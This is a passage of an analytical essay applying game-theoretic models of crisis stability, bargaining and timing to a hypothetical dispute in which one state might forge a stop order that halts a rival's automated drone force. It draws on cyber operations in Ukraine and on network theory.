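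The result also depends on each side preferring peace to victory. If B valued a successful strike at 6 instead of 4, and q exceeded 15/16, B would do better by attacking even if it were certain that A would wait. If the same were true of A, the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

### Sabotage in a game of chicken

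A disabling capability might also make a government less willing to compromise. Soper examined this possibility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). He built on Gartzke and Lindsay's work on cyber operations against nuclear command systems and added left-of-launch attack to the game of chicken, a standard model of a nuclear standoff.

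In the ordinary game, two states each choose whether to stand firm or submit. There are four possible payoffs, listed here from best to worst:

- w, for standing firm while the opponent submits;
- c, for the compromise that results when both submit;
- s, for submitting to an opponent who stands firm;
- d, for the general nuclear exchange that results when both stand firm.

Soper then introduces p, the chance that a state's attack will fail because its opponent has interfered with it before launch. A high p for B means A is good at sabotage. If both states stand firm and both attacks fail, each gets c. If only A's attack fails, A gets s and B gets w.

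Consider A's choice when B stands firm. If A's own attack is going to fail, A ends up exactly where submitting would have left it, so only the case in which A's attack works affects the decision. In that case, standing firm instead of submitting gains A the difference w − c if B's attack fails, and costs it s − d if B's attack succeeds. The gain and the loss balance when B's chance of failure is

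p* = 1 / (1 + (w − c)/(s − d))

If p is below this threshold for both states, they are still playing chicken. The game then has three equilibria (outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone). In two of them, one state stands firm and the other submits. In the third, both choose at random with fixed odds. If p is above the threshold for B only, A stands firm whatever B does, and B has to submit. If p is above the threshold for both, both stand firm.

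The worse the war would be, the more effective the sabotage must be. Let w = 10, c = 5 and s = 0. If a nuclear exchange is worth d = −95, the threshold is 0.95, so A would have to expect to stop more than nineteen out of twenty attacks before its capability affected the game. Soper thinks real nuclear standoffs are like this, and that only extremely robust capabilities would matter in them. If d is only −5, the threshold falls to 0.5. He did not model conventional forces, but a war in which the defeated side loses an island and a fleet of drones is closer to the −5 case. A mediocre exploit that would be irrelevant between nuclear powers could therefore change how A and B behave.

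Suppose d is −5 and each side's attack has a 0.7 chance of failing. A's expected payoffs become:

| | B stands firm | B submits |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| A submits | 3.5 | 5 |

Each side does better by standing firm, whatever the other does, so they end up with 4.1 each when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and with these payoffs it persists whenever both sides have the same p, between 0.5 and 1. In ordinary chicken, fear of the worst outcome gives at least one side a reason to back down, but that reason disappears here because each side stops most of the other's weapons.

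### Why sabotage may not reduce the danger

In Soper's model, sabotage below the threshold does not change the probability of a nuclear exchange, even though it stops some attacks. In the equilibria where one side submits, that probability is already zero without sabotage. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, sabotage leads them to stand firm more often, by exactly enough to cancel its effect.

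With d at −5 and no sabotage, each state stands firm half the time, so the chance of an exchange is 25 percent. If each attack has a 30 percent chance of failing, each state stands firm about 71 percent of the time. Since 70 percent of its attacks work, its opponent still faces a 50 percent chance of a working attack. The chance that both states stand firm and both attacks succeed is again 25 percent.

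This happens because a state will choose at random only if it expects the same payoff from standing firm as from submitting, and that balance depends on how likely the opponent is to deliver a working attack. Sabotage makes a firm opponent less dangerous, so the opponent has to stand firm more often to restore the balance. It is odd that a state would stand firm more often because its own weapons have become less reliable. But the more general point, that protection can encourage risk-taking, holds even if governments don't randomize this precisely.

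The political scientist Robert Powell reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). He argued that an American missile defense would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States unless the defense was extremely effective, because Washington would press its interests harder in a crisis. In his account, the risk would rise even if the government understood the limits of its defenses.

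Soper also adapted one of Powell's models of brinkmanship, in which a state's resolve is the largest risk of a nuclear strike it will accept to prevail. With w = 10, s = 0 and d = −95, that risk is about 9.5 percent. If a state gains a 50 percent chance of stopping its opponent's attack, and the opponent gains no such capability, that risk doubles to about 19 percent. An improvement too small to cross the threshold in the one-shot game can still considerably increase the risk a state will accept.

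When both sides are above the threshold, a general exchange is less likely. At p = 0.7 its probability is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, compared with 25 percent in the random equilibrium without sabotage. But Soper counts an exchange only if both attacks get through. Since both sides now always stand firm, there is a further 42 percent chance that exactly one attack gets through. The main model gives the victim of that attack the payoff s, the same as for backing down, even though it has been hit by nuclear weapons.

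He changed this in the brinkmanship version, where a state gets d whenever it fails to stop an attack. The correction matters most when war is catastrophic. With d at −95 and equal capabilities, standing firm against a firm opponent is never worthwhile for any p below 1. With d at −5, the threshold stays at 0.5. The revised payoffs therefore give less reason to worry about nuclear standoffs, but about as much reason as before to worry about A and B.

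Results in this field often depend on the details of the model. In *Crisis stability games*, Bracken and Shubik (1993) solved two models of escalation from conventional to nuclear war and found that the solution could switch from holding back to preemption, depending on the structure of the game and the values of the outcomes.

A larger gap in Soper's model is that both states choose at the same time and p is the same however quickly they act, so neither gains anything by hurrying. The model can therefore show when sabotage makes governments ready to stand firm, but not when they would start a war to use the sabotage before the opponent acts.

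Fear also works differently in the two kinds of game. A has reason to give way in chicken if it believes B will stand firm, but reason to attack in the r* example if it believes B will attack. Economists call the actions strategic substitutes in chicken and strategic complements in the r* example. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) finds in a bargaining model that challenges to the status quo are substitutes if conflict is very damaging or if moving first brings only a small advantage. A good exploit against a conventional force could remove both conditions.

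### From advantage to war

An advantage in striking first does not necessarily lead to a first strike. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games in which such an advantage exists but war never follows. He identified four general conditions that together guarantee this, and concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors. In *Stability and the lack of control* (2009), a book chapter on the same class of games, he states the result in its strongest form, that the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero.

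The r* example leaves out an option that shows how this could happen. In Powell's account of brinkmanship, a state can quit at any step, so suppose A can concede the island and be left alone, an outcome worth 0. A can now wait, strike or concede. If q is 0.5, striking is never worth more than −3, so A would rather concede than strike no matter how afraid it is. Even if q is 0.9, striking beats conceding only while r is below about 0.21, and in that range waiting is better than either. Striking can be the best of the three only if q exceeds about 0.90. If the strike were certain to work, A would wait when r was below 0.09, strike when it was between 0.09 and 0.29, and concede when it was higher.

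Backing down therefore removes most of the danger in the example, provided A believes that B will stop once it has the island. If B has found a way to freeze A's whole force, A may doubt that B's demands will end there. A's leaders may also think that they would lose office if they gave up the island, in which case conceding is worth much less than 0 to them.

Powell's result applies to two nuclear superpowers, each able to inflict terrible damage in retaliation even after a successful first strike. But between A and B, a disabling strike might leave the victim unable to retaliate. Powell also shows that a crisis among M superpowers is completely stable if a state would need to think war more than (M − 1)/M likely before striking first, which is two-thirds for three powers. In the r* example, the threshold for q = 0.2 would pass this three-power test, but the threshold for q = 0.5 would not.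 A crisis that fails the test could still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

A government that is unsure of its opponent's motives has more reason to fear an attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, describe a "Hobbesian trap" in which each government knows what it would lose by attacking but not what its opponent would lose, and there is a small chance that the opponent would attack in any case. Suppose that of every 100 governments A or B might be facing, 10 would attack regardless. Another 15 would attack if they thought the chance of being attacked was at least 10 percent, 25 if they thought it was at least 25 percent, and the remaining 50 if they thought it was at least 50 percent. The first 10 make the chance 10 percent, so the next 15 attack too. That raises the chance to 25 percent, so another 25 attack, which raises it to 50 percent,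 and the remaining 50 attack as well. All 100 attack, although 90 would have preferred peace.

Schelling could not get this compounding from chances that both sides knew. It requires thresholds that lie close together. If the group of 25 would attack only at 30 percent, the process would stop with 25 attackers. A disabling capability makes the trap more dangerous because it lowers everyone's threshold at once. Baliga and Sjöström report that costly signals of peaceful intent, and sometimes ordinary talk, can improve the outcome, but that in general only a binding treaty removes the trap.

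In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon doubts that two governments would go to war merely because each feared the other might attack out of fear. If both preferred peace as long as the other kept it, he argues, they could surely agree on it by talking. He is more interested in cases where each side would attack even if it trusted the other to wait. In his example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated encounters do not make the promise credible either, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the other for breaking it.

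Fearon applies this to bargaining. Suppose A and B can divide the island or its gas revenues, and x is A's share. A wins a war with probability pf if it strikes first and ps if B does. War costs cA for A and cB for B, measured as fractions of the island's value. A will keep the peace only if x is at least pf − cA, and B only if x is at most ps + cB. As the advantage of striking first grows, pf rises, ps falls, and the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from both ends. It disappears when pf − ps is greater than cA + cB.

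This applies readily to the disabling strike. If intact forces are evenly matched and a successful disabling strike always wins, the gap between pf and ps is q. Suppose war costs each side 0.15. With no disabling capability, any share for A between 0.35 and 0.65 keeps the peace. At q = 0.2 the range narrows to 0.45 to 0.55, which leaves little room for error in negotiation. Above q = 0.3 no share keeps the peace, because each government could do better by attacking than by accepting any division that would also satisfy its opponent. This result does not depend on r. If war cost each side 0.3 instead, peaceful agreements would remain possible up to q = 0.6.

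Even when the range is empty, there are always divisions that both sides would prefer to fighting, because they can't both go first. But no one can enforce these divisions. Powell (2006) traces this problem, and others in which states cannot trust each other to keep an agreement, to large and rapid shifts in power. The discovery of a working exploit could be such a shift.

Fearon's argument assumes that both sides know the odds and can divide what they are quarreling over. A secret exploit would violate the first assumption, since B cannot bargain over a danger it has not noticed. He also assumes that striking first improves the attacker's chance of winning. If it only reduced the attacker's losses, the bargaining range would narrow without creating the gunslingers' problem. If it made total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely, governments that cared mainly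 about survival might become more cautious. An attack that either disables a whole force or fails completely could have some of this effect, partly offsetting the temptation to strike first.

Fearon also does not think that an empty bargaining range explains many actual wars. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then, and the advantage became a concern only late in the crisis. He considers preventive motives more common than preemptive ones. In his view, a first-strike advantage usually makes other causes of war worse, because it narrows the bargaining range, and governments can more easily miss a narrow range when an issue is hard to divide or they are bluffing. For A and B, moderate first-strike advantages are therefore more worrying than very large ones. An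 exploit with a one-in-five chance of working would not by itself make either government attack, but it might cause a negotiation to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

The same danger might also keep governments out of crises. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) models a first-strike incentive that depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. It finds that conventional war becomes much less likely when a state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. In the model, conventional war is risky because it might lead to nuclear war. If the result also applies to skirmishes that might lead to a disabling strike, A and B might stop sending patrol boats to harass each other around the island once they understood how quickly such a strike could follow. But they would have to understand this before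 sending the boats, and a government that keeps its exploit secret doesn't give its rival that warning.

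## One stop command for a whole force

In the worked example of A and B, a disabling strike either stopped the whole force, with probability q, or failed completely. Few attacks work that way. Bombing a depot or jamming a radio band weakens an opponent by degrees, and the attacker has to expect part of the force to survive. A halt channel is different because its owner designed it to stop every weapon.

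### Good for control, good for the enemy

A wants its stop order to reach every weapon, since a ceasefire won't hold if 50 drones out of 1,000 keep searching for targets. But if B can forge that order, B can stop every one of A's weapons. A also wants the order to work fast. A stop order that takes ten minutes is almost useless once sun glint has set off an exchange of fire, so the machines must obey without waiting for someone to confirm it. That leaves A's staff very little time to notice a false order and countermand it.

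A short message is more likely to get through a weak or partly jammed link, but it also gives the recipient less to check. A duty officer may notice that the target and place named in an attack order make no sense, whereas an order to stop is plausible at any moment in a crisis. To prevent a nervous captain from halting the fleet, A will also let only a few people send the stop order. Every drone then accepts it from the same few senders, so B needs to imitate only one of them to stop the whole force.

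A could design the weapons to require more proof that a stop order is genuine. But they would then be more likely to reject a genuine order received over a damaged link during a battle. The warning systems Schelling discussed involved the same kind of choice. Engineers who worry mainly about runaway weapons will make them easy to stop, which also helps B.

### A thousand drones

Suppose A has 1,000 drones and B has an independent 50 percent chance of disabling each one. On average, 500 survive. The standard deviation is the square root of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 16, so the number of survivors will almost always fall between 450 and 550. B has practically no chance of disabling 900 drones, which would be about 25 standard deviations above the average.

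Now suppose that a single stop order covers the whole force, and B has a 50 percent chance of forging it. The average number of survivors is still 500, but the actual number is either 1,000 or zero. B's chance of stopping at least 90 percent of the force rises to 50 percent. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many units fail together.

A could also divide the drones into ten groups of 100, each with its own halt channel. B has an independent 50 percent chance of capturing each channel. To stop 900 drones, B must capture at least nine channels. There are 1,024 equally likely combinations of success and failure. B stops exactly nine groups in ten of them and all ten groups in one, so its chance is 11/1,024, or about 1 percent.

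| Drones B needs to stop | 1,000 separate attacks | Ten groups | One stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 400 | Almost certain | 83% | 50% |
| At least 500 | 51% | 62% | 50% |
| At least 600 | Practically zero | 38% | 50% |
| At least 900 | Practically zero | 1% | 50% |

The single order helps B only if B needs to stop more than the average number. If stopping 400 drones were enough, B would do better with 1,000 separate attacks. But a first strike has to prevent or sharply limit retaliation, and 600 surviving drones could do great damage. The bottom row therefore matters most for crisis stability.

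These figures can replace q in the earlier formulas if stopping fewer than 900 drones counts as failure. If one order could stop each side's whole force, A's opponent would strike first if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 0.62. With ten groups on each side, the threshold is 0.99. In Fearon's bargaining model, where each side loses the equivalent of 0.15 of the island's value by fighting, no division of the island keeps the peace with one stop order, while with ten groups the range of acceptable divisions is almost as wide as before. The average damage is the same in both cases.

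A would presumably guard a single channel much better than it could guard each of ten, so 50 percent may be too high. But B could then stop the whole force by forging one order. A would have to reduce B's chance of doing so to about 1 percent just to match the protection of ten channels, each of which B has a 50 percent chance of capturing.

### Network structure and deliberate attack

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, makes a similar but broader argument about nuclear forces. Scholars disagree on whether cyber operations make nuclear war more likely, and she thinks they have overlooked the shape of the networks involved. The internet can lose very many of its nodes at random and keep working, because messages can take other paths. A network with a few large hubs and few paths between them breaks down after far fewer losses. States still have good reasons to build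 such networks, which are efficient and easy to control.

She combines this with entanglement, meaning that nuclear and conventional forces share parts of a network, and arrives at four predictions:

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled | Inadvertent nuclear use is likeliest | Accidental nuclear use is likeliest |
| Separate | Deliberate nuclear use is likeliest | Hardest to disrupt by cyberattack, but also the costliest and least efficient |

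Nuclear use is deliberate when a state chooses it to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. It is inadvertent when it grows out of a conventional war, such as when a state mistakes attacks on shared satellites for an attempt to disarm it. It is accidental when nobody decides to use the weapons, perhaps because an order is misunderstood.

A deliberate first strike is more tempting the more confident the attacker is that the damage will be widespread and lasting. A network with few hubs makes the attacker more confident about the damage, and keeping nuclear and conventional networks separate makes the attacker more confident about what it is hitting. Duplicate nodes and paths reduce the attacker's confidence, though they can also leave the owner unsure of its own weaknesses. The attacker's confidence may be unjustified, and Schneider cites wargame research suggesting that cyber exploits make players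 overconfident.

She considers command nodes the hardest cyber targets and the most dangerous vulnerabilities. They are few, they have few links, and orders flow through them in one direction. To reach them, an attacker would need to physically access cables on the opponent's soil or intercept encrypted signals. Success would give the attacker about as strong an incentive for deliberate nuclear use as any cyber operation could. States accept this vulnerability because having few command nodes also prevents rogue officers from launching. But she thinks a more likely route to nuclear use is an attack that corrupts data until operators stop trusting their systems and make a fatal mistake. She derives these claims from network theory and presents them as hypotheses, so they are more useful for identifying possible dangers than for estimating how large those dangers are.

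Schneider's reasoning about hubs applies well to automated conventional forces. A's drones are spread over a wide area, like a network of many small nodes, but if they all obey the same stop order, an attacker can treat them as one hub. Schneider finds a similar pattern in military intelligence, where a few centers process the data from many varied sensors.

Cutting off an opponent's commanders by destroying their hub may prevent nuclear retaliation, since nuclear weapons normally stay where they are until someone orders a launch, but automated weapons that already have their orders may keep fighting. If B bombed A's headquarters, it might face a thousand drones that nobody could call off. B would have to imitate A's commanders to stop the drones, which is harder than silencing the commanders.

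B might also accept much worse odds than a state attacking a nuclear command system, because failure would risk a war over an island rather than annihilation. Entanglement in Schneider's sense matters only if A or B has nuclear weapons. If A sent its stop order through a satellite that also served its nuclear forces, B's attempt to capture the channel could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

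### Why the stronger side might also hurry

Having the better force may not make a state more patient. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, gives a reason, which she calls the capability-vulnerability paradox. Digital networks make a military much more effective, but a military that can't fight without them gives its opponents something worth attacking first. Her example is the SA-3, an old Soviet air-defense missile. A digital upgrade raised its advertised chance of destroying a target from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99, but also added software and network connections that an enemy could attack.

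In a crisis, the weaker state knows that it will lose unless it cripples the stronger state's networks, so it has a reason to strike first. The stronger state knows this too, and may attack to protect the networks it relies on. The worked example left out the weaker state's motive because A and B were evenly matched. If B expects to lose an ordinary war and can win only by using A's stop order, it has much less reason to wait for A to attack.

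Schneider's best parallel for a halt channel is the logistics system of the F-35 fighter, which tracked each aircraft's condition and maintenance needs. A US Navy team of friendly hackers broke into it undetected. She warned that hacking the system could ground a fleet if there were no manual backup. A halt channel, unlike that software, is designed to stop weapons.

She thinks the most stable arrangement is a military that uses digital networks but can still fight without them. That requires keeping older equipment and training people in manual procedures, both of which are expensive. This would be especially difficult for an automated force, which has few people to take over.

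In 2016 Schneider relied on what she called a consensus that cyberspace favors the attacker, which other scholars have since disputed. Schneider (2019), in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, concludes more cautiously that greater centralization and dependence on data could create incentives for instability.

Altmann and Sauer see a similar danger in the weapons themselves. Autonomous swarms can be cheap, they keep the attacker's soldiers out of harm's way, and they can overwhelm a defense from many directions at once. Together, these qualities give a state a strong incentive to attack first. Altmann and Sauer expect crises to become less stable where both sides have such weapons, and they worry about swarms that must fire at the first sign of attack or be lost.

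A shared stop order would add to both problems. If B can't shoot down a swarm once it arrives, stopping it before launch may be B's best defense, so B has more reason to look for a way into the halt channel. And if A suspects that B has found one, A must worry about losing all its drones at once.

### Speed, intensity and control

The main objection is that covert cyber operations rarely achieve this much. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that they work by secretly exploiting someone else's system, which forces a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect after work on it begins. Intensity is the severity of the effects and the number of targets. Control is how well the attacker can direct the system and what happens next. An attacker can maximize at most two of these, and improving one usually weakens the others. For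 example, Stuxnet, the carefully calibrated sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, took about five years to develop.

He tested the theory on five disruptive operations in Ukraine that he attributes to hackers sponsored by Russia.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed days before a presidential vote | 20 hours |
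| Power grid in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost electricity | 6 hours |
| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | One substation went down | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Data destroyed for good |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets hit | Reversible |

Maschmeyer finds that only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power, cutting Ukraine's GDP by roughly 0.5 percent. The hackers achieved that scale by losing control of the malware, which spread to organizations in 65 countries, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

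A halt channel would ease some of these constraints. Attackers usually have to break into more systems to affect more targets, and each break-in increases the risk of discovery. With a halt channel, a forged stop order could reach A's whole force from one point. NotPetya began similarly. Hackers took over the update server of one accounting-software firm, and its customers' computers installed the malware as a routine update. NotPetya then spread by itself, whereas a forged stop order would affect only the weapons designed to obey it.

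Getting the order to work would still be difficult. The hackers who attacked Kyiv's grid in 2016 had prepared for more than two and a half years, but their most destructive technique failed because they misunderstood how the grid's equipment read network addresses. B also can't rehearse against A's real force. In both attacks on the grid, the victims or their power suppliers could return to manual control, so the attackers achieved little.

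Slow preparation matters less if B does it in peacetime and keeps its access until the crisis. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, US Cyber Command's operations take weeks or months because of how the organization was designed, so better organization might make them faster. Maschmeyer (2022), answering a critique by Healey (2022), maintained that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If so, they would be less effective for disarming an opponent in the first minutes of a war, a goal that is both very important and very urgent.

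The Ukrainian cases are limited evidence, however, because all five targets were civilian and Maschmeyer found no sign that Russia had coordinated the attacks with its military operations. Disabling a defender's weapons for six hours could do far more harm than a six-hour blackout that nobody exploits, because the defender might lose an island in that time.

### Mixed fleets and reserves

Armies buy drones from different makers over many years, and the drones run different software. Schneider thinks this variety protects nuclear forces, because an attacker needs a new exploit and new access for each kind of weapon. The same variety would protect A well against an attack that relied on a flaw in one version of the software.

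Having a variety of models helps less against a forged stop order, because the order works through software that is working as designed, and A will have tried to make every model obey the same order. If A hasn't finished doing this because each maker supplied its own control system, its force may already resemble the ten groups. That would be inconvenient for A's commanders but quite good for crisis stability.

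Dividing the halt channel would protect A less if groups that look separate share a navigation system or a type of chip. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that A's ten groups share a flaw that lets B stop them all, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. B's chance of stopping at least 900 drones then rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent.

Reserves outside the channel set a firmer limit on how much of the force a forged stop order can disable. If 200 of A's 1,000 drones can't receive the order, even a perfect forgery stops only 80 percent of the force. Crewed ships would serve the same purpose. However, A can't recall those 200 drones remotely, and the reserve discourages an attack only if B knows about it and thinks it could do serious damage.

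### How long a halt must last

The time B needs depends on what it plans to do while A's weapons are idle. Suppose B wants to destroy 900 stationary drones. Its first missiles arrive after 10 minutes, and it then destroys 20 drones a minute. The job takes 55 minutes, so a halt as short as the 2016 blackout in Kyiv would be long enough. If B can destroy only five a minute, it needs 3 hours and 10 minutes, which is longer than the Kyiv blackout but shorter than the six-hour outage of 2015.

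A's recovery could be slower than the power companies'. The companies' staff could switch to manual control, but A can't trust a remote restart order while B may still control the channel. If technicians have to reset each drone by hand and each reset takes 10 minutes, 50 technicians would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to restore 1,000 drones, even if they could reach every drone immediately. Some drones would return to service earlier, so B would want to destroy the most dangerous ones first. Any drone that the stop order forced down over the sea would be lost even if B didn't fire at it.

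Schneider similarly argues that if a cyberattack shut down a command facility by cutting its power or cooling, backups would soon restore the facility, so the attacker would have only a small window for a preemptive strike. A short halt therefore has little value unless B has its missiles ready beforehand, and preparing them might alert A.

Seizing the island would take longer than disabling its defenders. If B's landing ships must cross 150 kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour, the first troops cannot land for five hours. B would probably want to keep A's force out of action for at least half a day, or to destroy enough of it in the first hour that its recovery no longer mattered.

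In a longer war, even a halt of several days might not be decisive. The attack on Viasat disabled modems for weeks, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv, partly because Ukraine's forces had other ways to communicate. If A still had crewed ships, allies and factories that could build more drones, B would need to use its few hours of advantage to inflict losses that A couldn't replace.

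## Secret access that may not last

An exploit stops working once the victim finds and repairs the flaw. B can therefore use its access or keep it in reserve, but can hardly threaten A with it.

### Why an exploit makes a poor threat

Most weapons work less well once the enemy knows about them. Nuclear missiles are an exception, as Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. The Soviet Union kept most military matters secret, but it paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites watch its missile and submarine bases. Showing them did little harm, because nobody could intercept every missile and a single one could destroy a capital. This openness also gave both superpowers a similar idea of what a war would do to them, which made it easier to settle disputes without fighting.

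An exploit can become useless once the opponent discovers it. Stuxnet cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. If B describes its access in enough detail to convince A, A learns enough to close it. If B says only that it could stop A's drones, A has no reason to believe B, since a government with no exploit could say the same. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. It is an extreme form of an older problem: Japan could not use its ability to attack Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave its fleet in port after hearing the threat.

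Even a vague threat from B may now reveal enough for A to find the halt channel. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before a public patch existed, when he knew only roughly what the flaw involved. That case concerned open-source software, which anyone can search. A's halt channel would be secret, but A has its own code and could have its agents search it as soon as B hinted at the channel.

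One partial exception would be a device planted so deep in A's hardware that A could not remove it within the week or two of a crisis. B could reveal the device and demand concessions, although A could go back on the deal once it had replaced the hardware. Another partial exception is a general reputation for skill, which may make rivals cautious. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States gained some of this reputation when Stuxnet was exposed, but American officials plainly had not wanted that to happen.

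### How the two sides misjudge the balance

In Gartzke and Lindsay's account, secret access can lead to war through a series of reasonable decisions. B breaks into the halt channel, concludes that it would win, and sees no need to back down, while A counts its thousand drones and concludes that B should back down. B can't correct A's mistake without losing its access. Both governments stand firm, and A takes risks it would avoid if it knew its force might not respond. An ally that relies on A's protection may take such risks too.

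Fearon's bargaining model gives a rough idea of how large the misjudgment must be. Suppose again that war costs each side 15 percent of the island's value. B can stop A's force four times in five, no matter who attacks first, and would then certainly win. Otherwise the odds are even. B therefore expects to win 90 percent of the time and would rather fight than accept less than 75 percent of the island. A thinks the odds are even, so it would rather fight than give up more than 65 percent. The two sides fail to agree only because the exploit is secret. If A knew what B knows, it would expect to win only one time in ten and would give up the whole island to avoid a war.

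Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens if A detects an intrusion, or thinks it has. Their scheme, applied to the island, looks like this:

| | B has no working access | B has working access |
|---|---|---|
| A notices nothing | Deterrence holds | War is likeliest |
| A believes it has found an intrusion it can't remove | B can bluff, or A may rush to use its forces | B can demand concessions, or A may rush to use its forces |
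| A believes it has found and removed an intrusion | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

Detection can reduce the danger, because a government that learns it is weaker than it thought has more reason to compromise. The danger is greatest when a strong state faces a weak one, as with the United States and North Korea. The strong state can probably gain access, and the weak one may push a crisis close to war because it trusts a deterrent that no longer works.

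This analysis concerns nuclear crises, where both sides start with a fairly clear idea of how bad a war would be. Governments are much less sure how a conventional war would go, so A and B start with less shared understanding that a secret exploit could destroy. But neither expects to be annihilated if it misjudges, so each may be more willing to test the other's resolve.

### When to use access that may disappear

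B must also decide how long to keep its access in reserve. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modeled this choice for any means of exploiting a flaw in a target's computers. They used five quantities:

- **Stakes (s)** are what the holder would gain by using the access in the present situation. The holder knows today's stakes and how often each level occurs, but not when a given level will come up.
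- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the access will still work in the next period if the holder uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work if the holder does not use it now.
- **The discount rate (w)** is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. For a period of one year, they take it to be 0.9.
- **The threshold (T)** is the lowest level of stakes at which the holder will use the access.

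Let G(T) be the average gain on the occasions when the holder uses the access, and V the value of having it. Then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first part covers the periods in which the holder uses the access and may be able to use it again. The second covers the periods in which the holder waits and hopes that it survives. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

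The best threshold is the one that maximizes V. High persistence raises the threshold because the holder can wait for a better occasion with less risk of losing the access. High stealth lowers it because the holder can use the access today and still have it tomorrow.

A forged stop order would have almost no stealth. A would notice that its drones had stopped and would rebuild the channel, so let S be 0. For the stakes, Axelrod and Iliev offer a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, since the most important events in international affairs matter far more than ordinary ones. Say that 1 is a quarrel between patrol boats and 32 is a full-scale war over the island. The value of B's access then depends on the threshold as follows:

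| Threshold | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 13.7 | **11.0** |
| 8 | 15.7 | 10.8 |
| 16 | **17.4** | 9.8 |
| 32 | 16.4 | 6.9 |

If its access has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, B should wait for stakes of at least 16. If A is likely to patch the flaw soon, so that the chance is only 30 percent, B should act at stakes of 4 or more. B then uses the access on four of the six faces, for an average gain of 15, and V is 10/0.91, or about 11.

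These stakes leave out the harm B would suffer by starting a war. Espionage, which the model also covers, seldom starts one, but a disabling strike would. If war lowers each of B's six payoffs by 10, they become −9, −8, −6, −2, 6 and 22. B then never attacks over the four lesser disputes, however soon it expects to lose its access. It attacks only in the gravest case if P is 0.9, and in the two gravest if P is 0.3. So short-lived access still makes B quicker to strike, but only in disputes where the gain from a successful strike would outweigh the harm from war.

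Axelrod and Iliev think states sometimes get the timing wrong. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals to Japan in a dispute over a detained trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but Japan and other countries then invested in production outside China, so China could not apply the same pressure again. In the model's terms, China's hold on the market had high persistence and low stealth, and China would have done better to save it for a more serious dispute.

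The model has only one decision-maker. A does not fear an attack or react to B's preparations, and Axelrod and Iliev list a game between two armed sides as future work. They also assume that today's stakes do not help predict tomorrow's. They concede that this is doubtful over very short intervals, and it is probably wrong in a crisis that lasts a week.

### How a crisis shortens the time

When A puts its force on alert, its staff may issue new codes, install postponed updates, switch to reserve radio frequencies and cut links to maintenance networks, even if they don't suspect an intrusion. Any of these changes could accidentally close B's access just when B is most likely to want it. If the chance of losing access during the alert is 10 percent a day, access that would probably have lasted a year in peacetime has less than an even chance of lasting a week.

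Lindsay calls a wartime version of this the "cyber effectiveness window". Once fighting starts, damage alters the systems the attacker has penetrated, and the victim switches to wartime reserve modes, settings a military keeps hidden until it needs them. The attacker therefore has reason to hit its targets before it loses access. Gartzke and Lindsay see the same pressure in Canopy Wing. A blinded Soviet command would have rebuilt its links, making much of the stolen intelligence worthless, so the planners could expect only one chance to use it.

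An alert does not always end B's access, however. Updates can break things, so a commander who expects to fight soon may forbid changes to working software. B's access might then be safer during the crisis than before it. But B would have to guess which policy A was following, and A could introduce new codes without warning.

### The attacker's hurry and the victim's

Writers on this subject apply the phrase "use it or lose it" to two different pressures. B may hurry to use its access before A closes it, and A may hurry to use its drones before B stops them.

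The payoffs in the earlier worked example can isolate B's pressure. Suppose that only B has an exploit and that it works nine times in ten. Peace is worth 5, an ordinary war −10, and a strike now 2.6 on average. Let m be the chance that war will come anyway if B waits, and a the chance that B will still have working access when it does. If the access survives, B can strike at the outset of that war and again expects 2.6. B then does better by striking now if

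m > 2.4 / (15 − 12.6a)

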